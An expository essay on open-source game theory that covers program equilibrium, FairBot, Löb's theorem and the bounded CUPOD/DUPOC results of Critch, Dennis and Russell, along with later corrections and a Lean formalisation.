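# Critch, Dennis and Russell on Surprises and Problems in Open-Source Game Theory

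## Games between programs that read each other's code

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study games between computer programs that each receive the other's source code before choosing an action. They prove that a program which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy. They also prove that a program which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate ends up cooperating with its own copy. Both results hold provided the programs can search through long enough proofs.

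Critch, Dennis and Russell call this area open-source game theory. They have in mind both software agents and human institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the results concern the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once to cooperate (C) or defect (D), without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

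| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by using the other's space and keeping their own closed.

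If the second player cooperates, the first player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns one more point in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates. The second player has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Outcomes are written with the first player's action first, so (C,D) means that the first player cooperates and the second defects.

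### Program equilibrium

In this version of the game, two designers each write a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code, and its output, C or D, counts as its move.

Delegating the choice to programs does not by itself change the game. If the only programs were CooperateBot, which outputs C whatever it reads, and DefectBot, which always outputs D, the designers would face the same payoff table as before. The game changes when a program's action can depend on the opponent's code. The argument for defection assumed that the other side's move stays fixed when one's own changes, and a designer who switches to a less cooperative program can no longer assume this.

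A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither designer gains by submitting a different one. Let U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) be the designers' payoffs when the first submits p and the second submits q. Then (p, q) is a program equilibrium when U₁(p′, q) ≤ U₁(p, q) for every program p′ and U₂(p, q′) ≤ U₂(p, q) for every program q′. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the game between the designers. Two DefectBots are in program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium, and the question is whether a better outcome can be one too.

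Tennenholtz showed that one does, with a program that is barely a program at all:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two programs. This works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare, a point Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann. When both designers submit this program, the comparison succeeds and both get 2. If one of them submits anything else, the comparison fails and the remaining copy defects, so the deviating designer gets at most 1 and gains nothing by deviating. The cooperation doesn't require repeated play or an outside enforcer.

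The same device works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's threat point is the highest payoff that player can get when everyone else tries to minimise it, which is 1 in the table above. Tennenholtz's general program plays an agreed strategy if all the texts match, and if one player's text differs, it holds that player to the threat point. Any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, at random if necessary, and that give each player at least the threat point, therefore arise in some program equilibrium. Game theorists call a result of this kind a folk theorem. It shows which outcomes designers could sustain but is almost no help in predicting which one they would reach.

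The scheme's weak spot is its test for whether the two programs are equal. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on such games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that an extra space in one of the two texts is enough to break the scheme. It also breaks if one designer writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both designers meant the same thing, but they get (D,D). Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle".

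Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had each already proposed the copy-matching program. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee gave his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other. Oesterheld grants that designers who can talk beforehand may agree on a text. Matching becomes a problem when they write separately or at different times, or when the programs have a lot to do besides playing this one game.

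### Commitments between people and firms

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) applied similar reasoning to human institutions. A shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor has committed to a rule that depends on its rival. A party to a contract does the same by promising to honour it only if the other party also promises.

Such rules can fail to determine a single outcome. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both promises. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, both (C,C) and (D,D) fit. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by letting a commitment depend only on the other side's commitment, not on the action that results from it. For example, a shop's advertisement must set a price for every advertisement that the rival could print.

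Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, so both spouses can hire one and settle amicably. A flexible lawyer works like Tennenholtz's program, except that cooperation depends on the other lawyer's known type instead of a matching text.

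Kalai and colleagues also let each player decline to commit, and they close a gap in the earlier theorem. Suppose a lone fighter gets 10, anyone who gives way gets 0, and two fighters get 2 each. Players who randomise independently can secure at most 3.125 each, but they would average 5 each if a shared coin toss decided who gives way. The 2010 commitments make such a shared lottery possible. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not look natural in real life, and they leave it to other fields to determine which ones do.

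### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted a program that responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. The natural approach is to run that code, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld later avoided this problem by having each program occasionally cooperate at random without simulating anything. Giving a program a list of acceptable partners doesn't help much either, because its designer has to anticipate every one of them.

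Their answer was to have the program look for a proof. FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Peano Arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can be used to reason about programs because source code can be encoded as a number, which turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about numbers.

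Against simple opponents FairBot does what one would expect. CooperateBot provably cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it. DefectBot does not cooperate, so, as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true things, no proof of its cooperation exists and FairBot defects. By the same reasoning FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. (It does pass up the extra point it could take from CooperateBot, which Barasz and colleagues count as a fault and repair in a second program, PrudentBot.)

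When FairBot meets FairBot, the outcome is always (C,C), as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This is not obvious, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, as they do when two people each promise to do what the other does. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, because a designer who switches to a program that defects against FairBot meets defection in return, and their payoff drops from 2 to 1.

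### Löb's theorem

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it answered a question from Leon Henkin. Kurt Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, and Henkin asked what one can say about a sentence that asserts its own provability.

Write ⊢ X for "the proof system proves X", and □X for the formula, inside the system, which expresses that a proof of X exists. Löb's theorem holds for Peano Arithmetic and for systems that extend it:

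If ⊢ (□X → X), then ⊢ X.

In words: if the system proves "if X is provable, then X", then it proves X.

Löb showed that Peano Arithmetic proves "if X is provable, then X" only for those X that it already proves. This may be surprising, because everything the system proves about the whole numbers is true, so one might expect it to prove the statement for every X. To show that a proof of X exists, it is therefore enough to prove "if X is provable, then X" within the system.

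A story in Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* illustrates this. A man with rheumatism is thinking of visiting an island for its mineral baths. His doctor tells him that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if he believes it will. The man trusts the doctor completely and takes the cure, but then worries because he has no evidence that it works or that he will ever come to believe in it. On this island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. An islander tells him that if he ever believes the islander is a knight, the cure will work. By reasoning about that remark and his own beliefs, the man comes to believe that the cure will work, and if the doctor was right, it does.

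Belief stands for proof here, and the doctor's advice is the premise □X → X. An ordinary patient would not meet such an islander, but in arithmetic we can always construct a sentence that plays the islander's role, so the theorem does not have to assume one. The theorem does require that the man believe the doctor. If the advice were true but he had never heard it, nothing would follow about his beliefs.

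FairBot meets this condition by design. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If X has a proof, FairBot's code makes it cooperate, so X is true. Peano Arithmetic can verify this from the code, which gives ⊢ (□X → X), and ⊢ X follows by Löb's theorem. The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot has no instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection. It defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, and this difference breaks the apparent tie between the two outcomes.

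The argument also works when the programs' texts differ. Suppose two teams write FairBot in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first program cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) → (A and B), and "A and B" follows by Löb's theorem. The two programs therefore cooperate, whereas programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected.

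### What the 2022 paper set out to do

All this assumes programs that nobody could run. Before FairBot can defect, it has to establish that none of infinitely many candidate proofs shows cooperation. LaVictoire and colleagues say that their agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof. They treat this as a convenience and expect all their theorems to hold for programs with finite resources if the parameters are chosen well. Critch and colleagues, however, found it unclear whether existing results in logic were strong enough to give bounded versions of all the 2014 programs.

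Critch, Dennis and Russell give their own programs a length bound k, the length in characters of the longest proof a program will look for before it falls back on its default action. They reason about these programs using the bounded Löb theorem, Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A failed search is less informative than it was for FairBot, because there may be no proof or there may be one that is slightly too long, and the program has to act either way.

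Critch and colleagues also wanted results that hold for any programming language. Tennenholtz had invented a small language without loops, which guarantees that every program halts but leaves open what happens in other languages. Critch and colleagues write their examples in Python for readability, but they state their theorems about arbitrary computable procedures, since Peano Arithmetic can represent them all. The contrast with Tennenholtz is fair, but the step beyond the 2014 work is smaller, because FairBot already cooperates across languages, and Critch and colleagues concede in a footnote that the earlier results may be more general than they seemed.

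Critch and colleagues' last departure from earlier work is to start with two fixed programs and work out what happens when they meet. Tennenholtz, like Kalai and colleagues, had started with equilibrium, asking which pairs of programs or commitments nobody would want to abandon. But a designer can only judge whether a different program would do better by knowing what it would do against the opponent's. Critch and colleagues argue that people cannot yet predict this even for two short, fully specified programs, and that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium while they cannot foresee the result of a single game.

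## Proofs about a program that meets its own copy

The 2022 paper centres on two programs with nearly opposite rules. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") cooperates by default, while DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") defects by default.

```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's code:
    look for a proof, at most k characters long, that
        "the opponent defects against CUPOD(k)"
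    if there is one:  defect
    otherwise:        cooperate

DUPOC(k), given the opponent's code:
    look for a proof, at most k characters long, that
        "the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k)"
    if there is one:  cooperate
    otherwise:        defect
```

DUPOC is essentially FairBot with a length bound, which Critch (2016) had already studied. Each value of the bound k gives a separate program. The program goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof of the statement. The search always ends, but the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so nobody could run the programs as written for a large k. The theorems are about what the programs would output if they were run.

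### What the length bound does

When CUPOD meets DefectBot with k = 10, the outcome is (C,D). DefectBot does defect, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, so CUPOD's search fails and it cooperates by default. With k = 10⁹, the outcome is (D,D). Critch and colleagues think a hard-working undergraduate could write a fully rigorous proof by hand, and a billion characters is about 200,000 pages, so the search will find one.

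Two guarantees hold for every k and every opponent, as long as the proof system proves only true statements:

- CUPOD never exploits its opponent, so the outcome is never (D,C). If CUPOD defects, it has found a proof that the opponent defects, and the opponent therefore does defect.
- DUPOC is unexploitable, so the outcome is never (C,D). If DUPOC cooperates, it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and the opponent therefore does cooperate.

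CUPOD's guarantee protects only its opponent. DefectBot exploited CUPOD(10), and any other program can do the same if its defection is hard enough to prove. For these two reasons, many readers told Critch and colleagues that CUPOD seemed the nicer program, and that two CUPODs should find it easier to cooperate than two DUPOCs.

### CUPOD against CUPOD

When CUPOD(k) plays against CUPOD(k), with k = 10¹², say, each copy looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k), and defects if it finds one. So CUPOD(k) defects against its copy only if there is a short enough proof that it does. The two programs do defect, but Critch and colleagues go through three ways of thinking about this circle that all wrongly suggest they cooperate.

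Working upwards from smaller values of k, as one might with a repeated game, doesn't work here. The game happens once, and CUPOD(k) searches for a proof about CUPOD(k), not CUPOD(k − 1), so there is no smaller case to start from. The failure of this method is no evidence that every proof is long, so it doesn't justify concluding that no short proof exists and that both programs would therefore cooperate by default.

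Another is to say that both answers are possible. The programs could defect because they find a proof that they defect, or cooperate because they find no such proof. Each account is internally consistent, but the programs are deterministic and halt, so only one is true. Which one depends on whether there is a proof of defection at most k characters long, which can't be determined from either account.

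A finite proof can show that CUPOD defects by using a sentence that refers to itself. The most popular answer is that the search for a proof must fail, which assumes that the proof has to write out every level of an infinite regress. To prove that CUPOD defects, one would apparently have to prove that it proves that it defects, then prove that it proves that it proves this, and so on, and a proof that never ends can't fit into k characters.

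Critch and colleagues asked the matching question about DUPOC at several talks, to a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and DUPOC would defect against its copy. The figures are rough and the discussion meant that people did not answer independently, so this evidence is anecdotal.

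### The bounded Löb theorem

CUPOD and DUPOC need a version of Löb's theorem that counts characters, because a proof that is too long is of no use to them. Write □[n] X for "X has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In the form that Critch and colleagues use, the theorem says:

If ⊢ for all k > k₁, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), then there is a number k₂ such that ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k).

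The premise is that the system can prove that, for every k above some k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. The conclusion is that the system proves p(k) outright for every k above some k₂.

The function f must be computable and increasing, and it must grow faster than lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k. Critch and colleagues write this last condition as f(k) > c lg k for *some* positive constant c and all large k, but the argument requires it for *every* positive c. Writing k in binary takes about lg k characters, so with a small c there would not be room to state p(k), let alone prove it.

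The proof system has to meet four conditions as well:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to lg k.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply: for any proof of n characters, there is a second proof, at most e\* · n characters long for some constant e\*, that the first one is valid.

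Both results follow from the theorem by substitution. For CUPOD, let p(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", and let f(k) = k and k₁ = 0. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects, which makes p(k) true. The proof system can prove this implication from the code. By the theorem, p(k) therefore holds for every k above the threshold, so the outcome is (D,D). For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)", and the same argument gives (C,C).

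With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, two copies of the trusting program get 1 each and two copies of the suspicious one get 2 each. The default action makes no difference here, because for large k neither program ever reaches it. The outcome depends on which statement the program tries to prove, because its own code makes that statement self-fulfilling.

### How the proof gets round the regress

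The step that most people find hard to believe, that a short proof exists, is not visible in the theorem. Critch and colleagues sketch the argument for two DUPOCs in four steps. Let C stand for "both programs cooperate", leaving aside the length bounds for now.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that says "if this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate". In symbols, the system proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → C). A standard result in logic, the modal fixed point theorem, guarantees that there is such a sentence. In Smullyan's story the islander's remark does this job.

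2. Show that if Ψ is provable, then C is provable. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. Then there is also a proof of what Ψ says, which is □Ψ → C. And since the system can check its own proofs, there is a proof of □Ψ. Put the two together and the result is a proof of C. Nothing in this step depends on how the programs work.

3. Now use the programs' code. If C is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so □C → C. With step 2 this gives □Ψ → C. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so Ψ is true, and steps 1 to 3 have just proved it.

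4. Since Ψ now has a proof, □Ψ holds. Ψ says that in this case both programs cooperate, so they do.

For CUPOD, replace "cooperate" with "defect" throughout.

In the bounded version, all these proofs must be short enough for the programs to find. The general argument, stated for all k, has some fixed length. Applying it to a particular k means writing k down a few times, which adds a multiple of lg k to the length, and checking the resulting proof inside the system multiplies the length by at most e\*. The total is still a multiple of lg k, which is far less than k when k is large.

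### A gap in the published proof

In July 2026 OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol found that Critch's proof of the bounded theorem was incomplete as published, and suggested a fix. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, had asked the model to check a list of open problems, and he reports the finding in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026). Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

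Levine describes the requirement only as an "internal domination", and one must still establish it for a specific proof system before using the repaired argument for cooperation. The phrase probably refers to the growth condition on f. Critch's proof compares lengths *inside* the system, so at certain points the system itself must prove that f(k) exceeds the number of characters used, and it isn't enough for this to be true. The function f could be any computable function that grows fast enough, and no system of this kind proves every true statement about the growth of computable functions. If this is the gap, requiring that the system can prove the growth condition would close it. The argument would still apply to CUPOD and DUPOC, because they use f(k) = k, and comparing k with a multiple of lg k takes only elementary arithmetic.

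Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence than this guess in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They proved the theorem again for the case f(k) = k, and from it DUPOC's cooperation with its copy. They checked both proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their proof system is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions. In September 2026 Levine could cite only a version of their work for a purpose-built proof calculus. They also proved a slightly stronger conclusion than the one above, that for every k above the threshold, p(k) has a proof *of length at most k*, which the program's search requires. Their table of outcomes includes (D,D) for CUPOD against its copy.

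Duclaux and colleagues also removed Critch and colleagues' most important assumption, that the work needed to check a proof inside the system grows in proportion to the proof's length. They instead proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which took about 96,000 lines of Lean. This bound is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is at most some power of lg k, and any fixed power of lg k is smaller than k when k is large.

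Nobody has computed how large k must be for the theorem to hold. Critch and colleagues pose their puzzle for k = 10¹² but prove a theorem about "k large", which strictly speaking leaves the puzzle open. The Lean proof doesn't settle it either, because parts of it show that a proof exists without giving its length. For a sense of scale, the sixteenth power of lg k drops below k only when k passes about 3 × 10³², but that figure comes from a generous upper bound and the real threshold may be far lower. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for two copies of the bounded FairBot as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which a given pair of programs cooperates.

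### A proof that refers to itself

Even with every step in place, Critch and colleagues find the argument unsatisfying. The sentence Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to anything that the programs do. Their Open Problem 1 asks whether one can prove Löb's theorem without it, by means of a proof that refers to itself as a whole:

1. This proof is a proof of C.
2. Therefore □C.
3. By assumption, □C → C.
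4. Therefore C.

Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that such a proof exists. Part of its appeal is that people could follow it, and Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions signing a document like it.

The difficulty is all in the first line, which is the claim that the whole text, including that line, is a valid proof. Self-reference is possible, since a text can contain instructions for reconstructing itself, as some computer programs do. But every line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines, and nothing comes before this one. A solution would have to justify the claim within the proof, without assuming it.

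Critch publicly called for solutions in November 2022. The best-known result to come out of the discussion around this problem is a lemma by James Payor, from 2023. It does without Ψ, but it proves something a little different:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines.

```
1.  ⊢ x → (□x → x)         if x is true, then "if □x, then x" is true
2.  ⊢ □x → □(□x → x)       from 1: a proof of x yields a proof of "□x → x"
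3.  ⊢ □(□x → x) → x        the assumption
4.  ⊢ □x → x               from 2 and 3
5.  ⊢ □(□x → x)            from 4: line 4 has a proof, and the system can show it
6.  ⊢ x                    from 3 and 5
```

Payor's proof uses no sentence that refers to itself. It also relies on fewer facts about provability than the four steps above. The system only has to confirm the particular proofs already given, whereas step 2 needed it to prove that *every* proof of Ψ can be checked.

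To apply the lemma to cooperation, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if it can prove □x → x, that is, "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". If all the programs work this way, they all cooperate if □x → x is provable. This conditional is the lemma's assumption, so x follows. The programs can have different source code, and there can be any number of them.

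DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, which gives only □x → x. Payor's lemma needs the stronger premise □(□x → x) → x, meaning that the programs cooperate as soon as □x → x is provable, even if nobody has yet proved x. Lines 2 to 4 show that the stronger premise implies the weaker one. The converse requires knowing that x is provable whenever □x → x is provable, which is Löb's theorem. So applying the lemma to two DUPOCs already uses the theorem to be proved in Open Problem 1.

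The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* observes that Payor's condition for cooperating is equivalent to FairBot's. This is true for programs with no limit on the length of their proofs, but the equivalence also depends on Löb's theorem. With a length limit, the two designs may not be equivalent, because turning a proof of □x → x into a proof of x takes extra characters, and a program close to its limit may not have room for them. Duclaux and colleagues take up some problems from the 2022 paper, but not Open Problem 1.

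## Proofs about different programs that meet each other

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whatever DUPOC itself does. Critch and colleagues define two programs that look for proofs of conditional statements instead. CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") looks for a proof of the weaker claim that its opponent will cooperate if CIMCIC does. DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection") looks for a proof that its opponent will defect if DIMCID cooperates.

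```
CIMCIC(k), given the opponent's code:
    look for a proof, at most k characters long, that
        "if CIMCIC(k) cooperates, the opponent cooperates"
    if there is one:  cooperate
    otherwise:        defect

DIMCID(k), given the opponent's code:
    look for a proof, at most k characters long, that
        "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, the opponent defects"
    if there is one:  defect
    otherwise:        cooperate
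```

Here, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. It doesn't claim that A causes B. CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only when it has proved "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates." When it cooperates, the "if" part is true, so the opponent cooperates as well.

For large k, CIMCIC reaches (C,C) with its own copy and with DUPOC. DIMCID reaches (D,D) with its own copy and with CUPOD. All four proofs follow the same pattern, which DUPOC against CIMCIC illustrates best. Let p(k) be "both programs cooperate", and suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters. A few more lines, say c characters, turn it into the proof DUPOC searches for, that CIMCIC cooperates, or the proof CIMCIC searches for, that DUPOC cooperates if CIMCIC does. Both proofs fit into k characters if k is at least 2c, so both programs cooperate and p(k) is true. This implication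 is the premise of the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2, so (C,C) follows for every large k.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, though they might seem stuck because each is willing to cooperate if that would make the other cooperate. Critch and colleagues prove this with the bounded Löb theorem, but Oesterheld pointed out a simpler argument to Filan. The statement that CIMCIC has to prove about its copy is "If CIMCIC cooperates, CIMCIC cooperates", which is trivial to prove because both halves are the same.

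### An easy exercise with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues intended DIMCID to defect against anyone who would exploit its cooperation. In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what happens when it meets CooperateBot, and they answer (C,C) in a footnote. That seems right, since CooperateBot never exploits anyone.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that the answer is wrong and that for large k the outcome is (D,C). DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects". CooperateBot never defects, so this statement is true exactly when DIMCID defects. If DIMCID finds a proof of the statement, it defects, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable.

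Against any given opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough, just as DefectBot would. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is equivalent to "p or q". Any proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with a few extra characters, and DIMCID defects when it finds that proof, so p is self-fulfilling whatever q is.

Theorem 5.5 of the 2022 paper, which gives the two (D,D) results above, still holds because DIMCID defects in both. The correction also answers Open Problem 6, on what happens when DUPOC meets DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DUPOC therefore defects too. This argument uses only the bounded Löb theorem and a proof system that proves nothing false, so it should hold in the 2022 paper's original setting.

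Exchanging C and D everywhere in CIMCIC gives "Defect If My Defection Implies Defection", which Duclaux and colleagues call DIMDID. This is a different program from DIMCID, although the names suggest that DIMCID is CIMCIC with the actions exchanged. For large k, DIMDID does reach (C,C) with CooperateBot and (D,D) with DefectBot, the two answers that the 2022 footnote gives for DIMCID.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

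Open Problem 3 asks what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one. Critch and colleagues conjectured (D,C) for large k, which would give DUPOC 3 points and CUPOD none. We already know that the outcome can't be (C,D), because DUPOC is unexploitable. Each of the others says something about the two searches:

- (C,C) means that DUPOC found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and therefore that CUPOD's search fails.
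- (D,D) means that CUPOD found a proof that DUPOC defects, and therefore that DUPOC's search fails.
- (D,C) means that both searches fail and both programs fall back on their defaults.

Critch and colleagues reject a symmetry argument that DUPOC and CUPOD should play (D,C). The programs are mirror images, since exchanging C and D in one gives the other. According to the argument, they should therefore take opposite actions, which leaves only (D,C) because (C,D) is impossible. The argument fails because the exchange does not extend to the proof checker. If the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 1, a proof that some program outputs 0 might be slightly shorter than the matching proof that its mirror image outputs 1. With a limit of k characters, one search could then succeed where the other fails.

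Duclaux and colleagues made the shortcut valid by building a proof system in which the exchange does reach inside.

1. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom saying that one symbol is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which is which. The axiom also appears with the symbols exchanged, so that an exchanged proof needs no extra steps.

2. They measure a proof by counting its symbols, and every symbol counts the same. Exchanging the action symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of exactly the same length.

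3. They have to choose the names of programs carefully. Arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and exchanging two symbols leaves an ordinary number unchanged. So each name is an expression that contains the action symbols and computes the program's number. When the symbols are exchanged, the same expression computes the number of the mirror image.

4. DUPOC's search is for "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD's is for "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". Each of these statements is now the other with the symbols exchanged. If one has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other, and the two searches succeed or fail together.

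5. If both succeed, the outcome is (C,D), which is impossible. So both fail, and the outcome is (D,C).

This holds for *every* k because the argument uses no estimate of proof length, whereas the results that rest on Löb's theorem need k to be large. The argument also applies to any program that meets its own mirror image. For example, CIMCIC and DIMDID must take opposite actions, and since CIMCIC is unexploitable, the outcome is (D,C) again.

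Duclaux and colleagues claim the result only for their own proof system. Their argument requires that exchanging the actions preserve the length of a proof. Critch and colleagues don't require this symmetry, so the argument doesn't extend to every proof system they allow. Without the symmetry, any other outcome would still require one program to prove, in at most k characters, that the other's search fails. That may well be impossible, but the impossibility needs a separate proof. A designer who can choose the proof system can avoid the question by choosing the symmetric one.

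### Checking the results in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues formalised all of this in Lean, in about 159,000 lines with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions and statements themselves, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the proof.

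The kernel can't check whether the definitions mean what their authors intended. Ten definitions could be wrong in this way, including those of proof length, the programs' names and what it means for a program to play an action. A sceptic has to read those ten and trust the underlying logic library, but can skip the rest.

Their main table covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy. Lean confirms the outcome for 69 of them. The other nine depend on the same unsolved question in logic.

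### Proving that a search fails

A program often takes its default action, and to predict this, its opponent has to prove that the program's search finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues use a small program called AntiBot to show why this can take a lot of computation. AntiBot looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

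Suppose there is a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects against its copy. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so the system has proved something false, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. So there is no such proof, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, and it has a proof longer than k characters, which consists of checking every string of up to k characters and confirming that none of them proves the statement. In general, a program with bound k may be unable to prove that another search with bound k fails.

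An older question is related to how much longer such a proof must be. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". For any particular n, the system can prove Con(n) by checking finitely many cases. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof can't be shorter than some fixed positive power of n, but no one knows whether one of length about n exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem. It matters for these games because anything follows from a contradiction. If the system had a short proof of a contradiction, every search would succeed, so a proof that one search fails also shows that no such short proof exists.

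The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC, which is Open Problem 5, depends on whether CIMCIC can prove that if it cooperates, CUPOD does too. We know this is true because the proof system proves only true statements, so CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates. But CIMCIC has to establish as much of this as it needs inside the system, in at most k characters. If it can, the outcome is (C,C). If it can't, CIMCIC defects, and the outcome is (D,D) if CUPOD can prove that CIMCIC defects and (C,D) if it can't. Critch and colleagues were unable to rule out any of these three outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues don't rule any out either. They prove that if either program found the proof it was looking for, the system would also have a proof of Con(n), for n close to k, of length about k.

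### PrudentBot and a third action

Open Problem 9 is to find a bounded version of PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to gain the extra point from defecting against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot and with a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

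For that test PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot only because its proof search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that the search fails, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do. Barasz and colleagues warn that if PrudentBot used the weaker system for both tests, it would not cooperate with a copy of itself.

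Duclaux and colleagues answer Problem 9 with a program that looks for both proofs within k characters. It is unexploitable, and for large k it defects against CooperateBot. DefectBot has both properties too, but the point of PrudentBot was that it also cooperates with programs like itself. Nobody yet knows whether the bounded version does. This question is another case of the bounded consistency problem. If the proofs that the searches fail are short enough, the program reaches (C,C) with DUPOC and with its own copy; otherwise it reaches (D,D) with both. This version uses the same k for both searches, although the natural substitute for a stronger proof system would be a larger length bound for the test involving DefectBot.

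Open Problem 10 adds a third action, E for "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A player who encroaches on a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator loses 2, and if both players encroach, both get 0. Critch and colleagues ask for a program, CDEBot, that cooperates if it can prove that the outcome will be (C,C), defects if it can prove (D,D) instead, and otherwise encroaches. It should reach (C,C) with DUPOC, and (D,D) with a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects.

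That opponent never cooperates, so CDEBot defects against it only after failing to find a proof of (C,C). To predict the defection, the opponent has to prove that CDEBot's search fails, which is the same difficulty. Duclaux and colleagues do not address this problem.

### Proof against simulation

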